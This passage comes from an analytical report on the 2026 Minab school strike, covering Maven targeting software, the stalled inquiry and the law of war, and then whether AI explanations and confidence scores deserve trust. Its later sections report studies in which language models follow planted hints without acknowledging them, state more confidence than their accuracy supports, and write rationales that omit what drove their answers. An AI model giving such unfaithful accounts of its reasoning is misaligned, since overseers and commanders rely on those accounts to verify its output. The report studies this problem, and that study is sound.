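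Each of these sources may have reasons to favour a particular explanation. Former officers who helped to build military AI may want to protect it, Pentagon officials may prefer to share the blame with a contractor, and Palantir has a contract to defend. Bloomberg's sources probably knew the most, because they were involved in the inquiry and spoke after investigators had done most of their work. The March reports are good evidence that the record was wrong, but weaker evidence that Maven made no difference, because the inquiry had barely begun.

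In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports a similar view from former officials, who say the AI systems largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told him that commanders use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible.

A slower staff with the same database could have made the same mistake, as the Belgrade bombing showed. The evidence therefore does not support saying that AI chose the school by itself, or that the strike could not have happened without Maven. It supports the narrower conclusion that the site changed but its label stayed in the database, and Maven turned that label into a recommendation for the first day without anyone noticing that the reason for the target no longer held. Each faster step left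 less time for someone to notice, and some users thought the software was checking for such errors.

Checking for AI "hallucinations" would not have helped either. In a case reported the same week as Bloomberg's account, a chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components bound for Iran. At Minab, the software apparently fabricated nothing. The site had been part of a naval base, so a reviewer who checked whether the entry had a genuine source could have found one and still approved the strike.

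### What happened to the inquiry

Bloomberg reported that some military personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, and one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

The American military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Staff finished the first two stages for the Minab strike within a week. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

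Another explanation, which a US official gave Cohen, is that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said the military could have done both. Cohen's sources also suspect a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

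The independent investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. Central Command then "locked down" the results, the sources say, so that only a handful of officers could read them. American forces were still striking Iran, and the staffs planning those strikes could have learned from the interviews which shortcuts to avoid, but they didn't get the chance. Investigators do need some confidentiality, and witnesses may speak more freely if they know their words won't spread.

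Lawmakers say the investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command kept it. The official who spoke to Cohen said the failures needed further examination because they went back years and involved several layers of the military. That is a plausible reason for the delay, given how many agencies handled the entry, but by September officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

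The Pentagon responded faster after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Within a month, it had accepted responsibility and described what had gone wrong. The Minab case is more complicated, but the Pentagon could have admitted the strike before finishing its study of the causes. A UN fact-finding mission has meanwhile published its conclusion that there are reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

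### Central Command's new checks

Central Command has changed its procedures without waiting for the report. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relies on Bloomberg, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

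The changes address the right problem. A comparison with public maps would probably have revealed the school at Minab, which appeared on Google Maps. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Palantir added this check within about seven months of the strike, which suggests that it was technically possible earlier.

Checking target entries against maps and recent images is more useful than warning that entries are old, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes ten that are really civilian sites. An age warning marks 600 old entries, including all ten, so only one warning in 60 points to a real mistake. A busy commander may well dismiss them all. A check against maps and recent images catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. That makes about 59 flags, of which roughly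 one in seven is a real mistake. Analysts can look into 59 cases before a strike, and each flag can include what to look for, such as a playground.

The check in this example still misses one civilian site, which would now reach the commander on a list that software appeared to have cleared. In February, some users trusted Maven to perform a check it didn't perform, and in future they may assume that the check catches every civilian site. A flag also helps only if somebody has the time and authority to remove the target, and the commanders who went past the MIDB and MARS warnings did not allow for that.

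Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to discover that a barracks is now a clinic, somebody still has to change the official entry. Otherwise the next person or program to use the database will get the old label, just as the Minab entry stayed the same after the 2019 note. Pentagon officials also say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently, so a human commander has to act on what it finds.

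*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that the command was substituting these software checks for staff, after its civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person. Software can compare far more entries with public maps than ten people could. But the staff who use Maven want targets, while a specialist whose only job is to protect civilians has a reason to keep objecting when a commander is in a hurry.

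## What does the law of war require a decision-maker to know?

Central Command now relies partly on software to detect when a target on its list has become a school. Whether that is enough is both a practical and a legal question. The law of war sets out what people must establish before they attack, most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The law doesn't mention software or require anyone to explain its output.

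More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. They must still obey customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. Boothby (2026), a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the Protocol's main rules on attacks are customary law and so bind every state.

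The United States does not dispute that the duty to take precautions is customary law (Rona 2026, *The Iranian School Strike*). It has been slower to accept other parts of the treaty. The Pentagon once denied, in its Law of War Manual, that customary law included any presumption of civilian status. According to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar 2026), the manual has since 2023 included a duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives".

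### The three rules

The rule of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) stresses that last phrase because it rules out relying on what a building used to be. Article 50 counts anyone outside the armed forces as a civilian. Article 51(3) removes a civilian's protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

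The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) requires that the expected civilian harm from an attack on a lawful target not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive", and Germany's official view is that military advantage allows "no abstract calculations". Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, fears that software will encourage commanders to treat the judgement as arithmetic, for example by checking an estimate against a casualty cut-off. The limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths that officers reported in Gaza were cut-offs of this kind.

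Article 57 sets out the precautions that make the other two rules effective. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

Together the rules cover the same ground as the four questions an approver should be able to answer:

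| Question | Legal rule that depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| What is this target? | Is it a military objective, a combatant, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? (Articles 50 to 52) |
| How do we know, and how recently? | Has the attacker done everything feasible to verify it? (Article 57) |
| Why does striking it serve the aim? | Does the attack offer a definite military advantage, and how large is it? (Articles 51 and 52) |
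| Why this effect and this means, and not another or none? | Would another weapon, time or target put fewer civilians at risk? (Article 57) |

The law is less demanding than good staff work in two ways. It does not forbid a pointless campaign, as long as each attack offers some definite military advantage. It also addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a commander may rely on reports from competent staff instead of verifying everything personally, provided somebody has done the checking.

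### Feasibility and doubt

When Britain joined the treaty, it defined "feasible" as whatever is practicable or practically possible, given the humanitarian and military circumstances. The American manual similarly calls for diligence, not every conceivable step. A drone crew with twenty minutes can therefore lawfully do less checking than a staff with six months.

Feasibility also depends on rank. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that a measure may be beyond a junior commander's authority but within a senior one's, so the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command. An officer with ninety seconds to decide can't order a new satellite image, but the general who decided how many targets to strike on the first day could have chosen fewer. It would be odd if a shortage of time he created excused him from checking.

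Article 50(1) requires a person to be treated as a civilian when there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed. Britain interprets the rule on persons as applying only when substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed.

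Israel's Lavender system reportedly had a 10 percent error rate. An officer who knew only that figure about a man on its list knew there was a one in ten chance that the man was a civilian. Lawyers could argue about whether that is substantial doubt. But the duty to verify comes first, and if an hour's work would have removed most of the doubt, the officer could not lawfully skip that work just because the man was probably not a civilian.

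The presumption helps only if somebody has doubts about a target. There was no reason for doubt in the official entry for Minab, and there may be none in a list that shows every target in the same yellow box.

### Why the choice of effect is a legal matter

Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods. Nobody can apply that rule without knowing what the attack is meant to achieve. In the earlier example, a small bomb on the fuel depot's pump house looks inadequate if the order is to destroy the depot, but it is enough to stop the brigade before the river crossing, and it puts fewer people living nearby at risk. An approver who sees only "two 500-pound bombs" can't tell whether a less harmful option would have worked.

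Kumar cites a 2016 American executive order that lists adjusting the time of an attack among the feasible precautions. Software that searches only for immediate strikes could lead its users to miss an available precaution.

Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several targets for a similar advantage must pick the one expected to endanger civilians least. Suppose destroying either of two bridges would cut the same supply road, but only one carries the town's commuters. The planners have to know about both bridges to make this choice, so complying with the rule requires knowing about at least some of the targets that a ranking leaves out.

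### The reasonable commander

Courts judge commanders by the situation as it appeared to them at the time, not by what turned out to be true. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway and expected Soviet troops to pursue him. To deny those troops shelter, he had his forces destroy homes and other buildings across the province of Finnmark. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in retrospect. It still acquitted him on the charge over the destruction, though not on others, because it judged the situation as he had seen it.

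The tribunal excused a faulty conclusion on the condition that the decision-maker reached it "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". Although the judgment is sometimes read as protecting any honest mistake, it would not obviously protect a commander who approves a recommendation without considering anything.

The ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, later made the standard more exact when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians in besieged Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information" available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In one incident, shells hit a football tournament watched by about 200 people, including many children.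 Some soldiers were also present, but the judges said that even an attack aimed at the soldiers would clearly have been excessive.

Under the Protocol, doubt about a person's status before an attack counts in that person's favour, whereas under the *Galić* judgment, doubt in a criminal trial counts in favour of the accused. According to the ICTY's digest of the case, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. An attack can therefore break the Protocol's rule on doubt without anyone being guilty of a crime.

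According to Boothby, investigators must judge planners on the information they had at the time, but attackers are responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible beforehand. States disagree about how far this responsibility extends. Kumar lists Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands among those that require accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilian movements before an attack. The American manual puts more weight on good faith and the information available.

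Automation makes it harder to say what information was "available". The 2019 note about the Minab site was available to American intelligence but not to the target developers. A warning can be technically available but useless in practice if it takes three clicks to find. If the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have obtained, the software's design is legally relevant because someone decided what its users would see.

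A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes an officer with ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and an allied staff the officer has never met built the case. The reasonable commander test still applies, but published Australian doctrine has not settled how to apply it to a recommendation that the commander can't fully audit. The article proposes that a legal officer first ask whether the target is lawful based on the verification the force holds, "independent of the AI".

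### Must an approver understand the recommendation?

The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) argues that an approver must know what information led the software to recommend a target and how the software weighed it, because a commander can hardly verify the target otherwise. Neural networks make this difficult, since one output can involve millions of calculations that even the designers can't turn into reasons a person would recognise. The law requires decision-makers to judge reasonably and determine the facts honestly, and on this view nobody can do either with facts they have never seen.

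One reply is that officers have always depended on things they can't inspect. Pilots trust altimeters without knowing how the circuits work. Commanders act on intercepts from agencies that won't reveal how they got them, and on reports from informants whose reasoning they can't check. A good record justifies this trust. If tests show that software identifies missile launchers more reliably than trained analysts do, ignoring it could kill civilians, and a commander who did so might be failing to take a feasible precaution.

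Critics of opaque systems accept part of this. The Lieber Institute thinks such systems may well be more accurate than people at recognising combatants and equipment. In observations published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross sees nothing unlawful in using computerised aids and says that software can help commanders assess all the available information, as the law requires them to.

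The argument for tested reliability is strongest for something like a tank. Engineers can photograph thousands of tanks, trucks and tractors, run the software on the pictures, and count the mistakes. The approver can also look at the image and see whether it shows a tank, so he or she doesn't need to know how the model found it.

Software might flag a man as taking a direct part in hostilities because of his phone calls and movements. A photograph can't settle whether he is, and the evidence the software used may be the only evidence there is, so an approver who can't see it has nothing to verify. The Lieber Institute quotes a US naval handbook that says international law has no definition of direct participation, and that combatants must decide honestly from all the relevant facts. The answer can also change within a day, since a farmer who carried ammunition in the morning may no longer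 be taking a direct part by the evening.

Testing is weaker here too, because a test needs a list of correct answers, and for direct participation that list would usually consist of earlier judgements by analysts. A score of 95 percent means that the system agreed with those analysts 95 percent of the time. If they tended to mistake policemen for fighters, the software could make the same mistake and still score well.

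Most targeting decisions fall somewhere between these two:

| Judgement | Can the approver check it without the software's reasons? | Can testing establish reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| This object is a tank | Usually, from an image | Yes, in conditions like those of the test |
| This building is still a barracks | Often, from recent images and public sources | Partly, if somebody confirms a sample on other evidence |
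| This man belongs to an armed group | Rarely, unless he is in uniform or carrying arms | Only if investigators can establish who the members are |
| This civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities | Only by seeing the act or the evidence for it | Poorly, because the correct answers are themselves judgements |
| The civilian harm would be excessive | No, because it is a judgement about values | No |

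Even the first row has limits because, as the ICRC points out, enemies deliberately deceive, which can quickly make training data obsolete. For example, software tested on real tanks may fail when the enemy uses inflatable decoys.

The comparison with informants also helps the critics. Intelligence services assess an informant's individual reports even when the informant has a good record. NATO's grading system rates the source's reliability separately from the credibility of each report, which depends partly on whether other information confirms it. A handler can also ask how the informant knows. An approver who receives only a score of 0.94 has less information for judging a target than an officer reading a highly rated informant's report.

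The ICRC's position fits these distinctions fairly well. It says that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available sources. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge an output, to cross-check it against another source, and to have enough time to do so. The duty is to verify the target, and an explanation is one way to do that. Where independent evidence exists, the approver may not need the software's reasons. Where none exists, those reasons, or at least the evidence behind them, are indispensable. (Whether a system's explanation of itself deserves belief is a separate problem.)

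Proportionality remains a human judgement. Software may estimate casualties well, but a person must weigh them against the military advantage, which the Lieber Institute notes changes with the course of the war and the commander's plans.

### How lawyers have assessed Minab

Legal analyses of the Minab strike agree most about the duty to take precautions. Rona thinks the attack "almost certainly" broke it. Just Security finds it hard to see how "everything feasible" could include using data that was years out of date for a fixed building whose new use was visible in commercial images. Boothby reserves judgement on the facts but notes that the long build-up gave planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets carefully. The test is whether a precaution was practically possible, and looking at a recent image was, even though analysts had the best defence available, that they had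 thousands of entries to update.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) says that planners can configure systems such as Maven to use particular datasets, flag old data and prompt further checks. It argues that if the staff fed such a system outdated information, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The institute wrote this in March, when reports suggested that AI was probably not the main cause of the strike. The argument looks more relevant after September's reports that some staff expected Maven to catch old records.

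Lawyers disagree about whether a sincere mistake can violate the rule of distinction. Boothby says the attack appears to have violated it, because the school was a civilian object. Rona finds a violation doubtful if the attackers believed in good faith that they were hitting the base. Just Security explains the difference by noting that the basic obligation is objective, but the United States considers a reasonable belief held in good faith enough to satisfy it. Even on the American view, then, compliance depends partly on how carefully anyone checked the target.

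The proportionality rule adds little. Staff who expected an empty military building would have estimated almost no civilian harm, so the attack would have passed the test. Rona concludes that the rule doesn't apply when the whole premise of an attack is a mistake.

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further than most of these authors and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes the mission's view that American forces hit the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered this to be recklessness, which is worse than negligence.

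"Indiscriminate" seems an odd word for a precise hit on a chosen building. Rona had written in March that the charge normally applies where an attacker is indifferent to what will be struck. The mission seems to have reasoned that an attacker who knows the information may be wrong, and fires without checking, is indifferent in that sense. Rona says in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

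The mission also reports a different reason for the strike, saying the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials have described an old database entry that nobody corrected. Both could be true if a report about the commander drew attention to a site already on the list. But confirming that a commander is in a building requires different checks from confirming what the building is. The unpublished American inquiry could presumably show which reason the planners had.

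The UN fact-finding mission on Iran is not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than criminal proof. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation for the victims.

Iran also had duties. Article 58 requires states to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations, and Boothby thinks locating a school beside a naval base was a clear breach. Under Article 51(8), though, one side's breach doesn't release the other from its duties towards civilians.

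*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that the law is not suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after an attack that kills civilians. The Minab case supports this argument. The March analyses assumed that nobody had warned the commanders, and only in July did the public learn of the database warnings that senior officers reportedly bypassed. Those warnings move the case from carelessness towards recklessness.

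### A state's breach and an individual's crime

A state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, regardless of which person in them made the mistake. A court could therefore consider the analyst's unread note, the uncorrected entry, the skipped check and the missile strike together, and conclude that the United States breached the law even if no one person knew everything.

Criminal law doesn't add people's knowledge together in that way. On the reported facts, an American analyst may have known by 2019 that the building was a school, but had no known part in the strike. The officers who set the coordinates took part, but apparently didn't know it was a school. The senior commanders who went ahead despite the database warnings knew that some entries might be wrong, but not which ones. Perhaps nobody had both the involvement and the knowledge that guilt requires.

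| Route to accountability | What somebody must prove | Main obstacle at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the United States | American forces or agencies broke a rule | Finding a court or other body with jurisdiction |
| War crime under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court | Intent and knowledge | Nobody involved is known to have realised it was a school; neither country has joined the court |
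| War crime under custom, including recklessness | A person consciously took an unjustified risk | American military law generally requires a deliberate act |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A service member knew, or should have known, of a duty and neglected it | Tying the failure to one person; civilian staff are outside its scope |

Failing to take precautions is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute. Rona, who helped draft the elements of the Statute's crimes, says the drafters deliberately left this offence out because they considered the standard too vague for criminal punishment. The Asser Institute replies that a gross failure to verify a target can still be evidence of intent or recklessness.

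International tribunals and the American military disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The *Galić* judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", and Kumar shows that other international tribunals and inquiries have reasoned similarly. The American military reads the word more narrowly. After its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, it found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but declined to call the attack a war crime, saying that label is typically reserved for intentional acts.

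It is also unclear how the law treats risk across a large target list. Suppose a commander believes that 1 percent of the sites on a list of 1,000 old entries are civilian. The risk of a mistake is small for any one building, but the expected number of mistakes across the list is ten, and at least one is practically certain. The mission speaks of a "substantial risk", but a court would have to decide whether that means the risk to this school or the risk created by approving the list without a check. Only the second reading would cover a commander who knowingly accepts a few wrong targets without knowing which ones they are.

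According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the more realistic charge because it doesn't require proof that anyone intended to hit a civilian object. Prosecutors would still need to show who had the duty. Each step at Minab had a responsible office, and a legal review based on the same outdated entry would not have revealed the mistake. Rona thinks the people who set the policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the strike, because commanders can be liable for violations they should have foreseen. He also thinks the speed and complexity of AI make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent mistakes.

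## Can the system explain its recommendation, and should anyone believe it?

When there is no independent evidence about a target, an approver has to rely on what the software can show for its recommendation. People use "explanation" for at least four things it might show. If the software recommends a warehouse as an ammunition store, for example, it could link to two drone images and an intercepted call, give a confidence of 90 percent, highlight the loading bay as the part of the image that mattered most, and add a paragraph on why the warehouse is worth striking. An approver could have all four and still not know whether the warehouse contains ammunition.

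| Explanation | Which of the four questions it helps with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the source evidence | How do we know, and how recently? | The sources may be old, copied from each other, or chosen because they agree |
| A confidence figure | What is this target? (how likely the label is to be right) | The figure may not match how often the software is right |
| An account of which inputs moved the output | What is this target? (why the software gave it that label) | A sensible-looking reason can come with a wrong answer |
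| A rationale written by a language model | Any of the four, in words | The text may leave out what actually produced the recommendation |

### Links to the evidence

Software can link a recommendation to its evidence by keeping a pointer to each original record as it combines them, or a language model can search a store of reports and cite what it finds. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would attach to every recommendation a justification the user can trace to its sources. The proposed measure is the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence. Nobody has built the system yet, and the measure doesn't check whether the evidence is current. A recommendation to strike the Minab school could have met the standard with a complete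 chain leading to a database entry that was years out of date.

An approver can use links without trusting the software, which is a large advantage over the other kinds of explanation. Anyone who opens the two drone images can see whether they show ammunition crates or sacks of flour. But a link proves only that a source exists, not that the source produced the recommendation, and a system built to support its own recommendations may never link to a report that contradicts them.

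### What a 90 percent confidence figure must mean

An image model gives each label a score between 0 and 1, which screens often show as a percentage. The score is a probability only if the model is calibrated. Under the standard definition, given in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a calibrated detector is right about 80 percent of the time when its score is 0.8. If calibrated software labels 1,000 buildings as ammunition stores at 90 percent, about 900 should be ammunition stores, and a commander who strikes them all should expect to hit about 100 buildings that are not.

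A figure that is correct on average can still be wrong for some buildings. If half of those buildings are in open country, where the software is right 98 percent of the time, and half are in towns, where it is right 82 percent, the overall rate is 90 percent. That figure is too high for every building in a town, where mistakes probably kill the most people. A calibrated figure can also be useless. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters, software that gave everybody a 2 percent chance of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish the fighters from anyone else.

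A 90 percent figure is useful only if it refers to the claim that matters, which is that the building holds ammunition now, not that it looks like a warehouse. The figure also has to come from tests in places and conditions like the present ones, and right answers have to score higher than wrong ones.

Calibration often fails when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two collections where every model received the same colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for clean pictures. Under heavy cloud, it grew to 44 points for models trained on satellite or aerial imagery and 25 points for those trained on ordinary photographs. At the worst cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15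 percent, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld almost none. One correction they tried roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

These models were classifying scenes and land use, not looking for launchers, and armed forces may run better tests in private. But Lehmann and colleagues also reviewed 152 papers on models for geographic data, and none reported a calibration measure. A force that buys such a model should probably assume that nobody has checked its calibration until the supplier shows otherwise.

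Users can also ask a language model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the answer is just more text. Training teaches a model the words people use when they feel sure, but not whether those people turned out to be correct. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Fable 5, stated confidence matched accuracy much more closely when the evidence was clean. Its most confident answers had an average stated confidence of 94.5 percent, and 94.8 percent of them were correct. When the evidence was buried, which is usually closer to what analysts find in intelligence files, accuracy fell to 88.9 percent but stated confidence fell by only one point.

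On very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can be far higher than its success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a version of GPT-5.6 Sol 100 open conjectures in geometry. It put its average chance of success at 62 percent but resolved only 10 percent. It tended to give higher chances to the ones it resolved, so its estimates were still of some use. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), by contrast, the stated confidence of five out of six leading models gave no useful indication of whether an answer was right.

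A model's accuracy is not a reliable guide to its calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Maven's users can reportedly choose among several language models, so a stated confidence of 90 percent may mean something different in each, and someone would have to measure calibration separately for each model and task.

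### Heatmaps and counterfactuals

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. For an image, this usually produces a heatmap of the areas that raised the score. Some methods calculate these shares from signals inside the network, while others hide or change parts of the input and measure how much the score changes. A counterfactual explanation describes a change, preferably the smallest one, that would have reversed the output, such as "without the trucks at the gate, this building would not be on the list".

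Both kinds of explanation describe the software's behavior rather than the building. They help an approver who can compare them with the image and notice, for instance, that the highlighted trucks belong to the flour mill next door. The hope is that a heatmap highlighting the wrong place will reveal a wrong answer.

Medical imaging provides a large test of that hope. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made more than 300,000 decisions. On a set of X-rays that radiologists had marked, the hottest point of the better network's heatmap fell inside the diseased area 58 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the radiologists.

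They also measured how much of each heatmap fell on the chest, where the evidence for a diagnosis should be. At the first hospital, 63.6 percent of the better network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half whose heatmaps fell most on the chest raised this slightly, to 64.8 percent. In Hanoi, the same method cut false alarms from 56.6 to 50.3 percent, but selecting by the network's own confidence cut them to 42.1 percent. A doctor who had learned at the first hospital which heatmaps to distrust would have distrusted the wrong ones in Hanoi.

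By this measure, the heatmaps contained very little information about which findings were wrong, so a more careful reader couldn't have used them to find the errors. An expert might see more in a heatmap than the measure captures. Heatmaps may be even harder to use on overhead imagery. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) describes heatmaps of satellite images as difficult to interpret at their scale, and apparently less reliable over uniform land such as desert.

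Counterfactuals can fail in a different way, by missing factors that mattered. Suppose the trucks, the guards and the intercepted call would each have been enough to put the warehouse on the list. Removing any one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes this problem in explanations of refused requests, where an applicant can fix the stated reason and still be refused. Software can avoid it by testing combinations, although their number grows quickly with the number of factors.

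### Are written rationales faithful?

A language model can answer all four of the approver's questions in good prose, but it is hard to know whether its answers are faithful, meaning that they report what drove the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unfaithful explanations that leave out something that influenced the answer from those that cite something that didn't. Researchers usually can't observe these influences directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how they instead change one thing in the prompt, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

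*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. In 70 percent of these cases, its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across models.

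An earlier study by Chen and colleagues in 2025, whose figures Young reports, found lower acknowledgement rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 75 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but his hints were more explicit, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Classifying the same answers by a different method also raised Young's overall figure from 70 to 83 percent. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but in every version of the test, many answers didn't acknowledge a hint that had influenced them.

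For targeting, the rates for each type of hint matter more than the average. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79 percent of the time when it came from supposedly unauthorised access to the answers, 54 percent when it was the professor's opinion, and 36 percent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Target files are full of expert opinions and earlier judgements. A model summarising a site like the one at Minab could rely on the old military label and then write mainly about the fence and the nearby piers.

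Approvers also tend to see the final answer, which is the least informative part of the output. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 88 percent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 29 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Showing officers the full reasoning would help, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that some models settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning afterwards. A long chain of reasoning therefore does not always show how the model reached its answer.

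*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary recommendations, without the misleading hint planted in the earlier tests. The researchers had Claude, GPT and Gemini models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and name the three facts about each client that mattered most. They then changed one fact at a time and recorded how often the recommendation changed. In 58 percent of the answers, some fact the model had left out affected the recommendation more than at least one it had named. The same was true of 26 percent of answers in a second task, in which the models scored the risk of user requests.

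In that second task, the models most often cited attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, although plain requests for harmful help had more influence on the score. A target summary might similarly put the most alarming fact first even if a more routine one had more influence on the recommendation. More computation seems to reduce the omissions. On a related measure, where one fact was kept and the rest were hidden, GPT-5.4's rate in the adviser task fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest reasoning setting.

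*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, because the models' answers vary from run to run and asking for an explanation can itself change the decision. This is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, though Pawar and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by running each changed input three times. Flaws in the tests still don't justify trusting a rationale that nobody has tested.

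A written summary can still be useful if staff treat it as a set of claims about the target. An analyst can check a claim such as "The warehouse received crates on Tuesday" against a dated report, but the claim may be true even if the model recommended the warehouse for another reason. An approver has no good way to check a claim about the model itself, such as "I recommend this target because of the crates." So a summary should not go into the target folder as the rationale for a strike unless an analyst has checked its claims, looked for omissions, and signed it.

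### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In the experiments closest to this problem, explanations made people accept more advice, including wrong advice. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drone networks. The software's verdict was right for 14 of them. One group saw only the verdicts, another had a dashboard with attributions and counterfactuals, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same material.

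| What people saw | Correct decisions | Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 74% | 29% |
| Chatbot | 71% | 11% |

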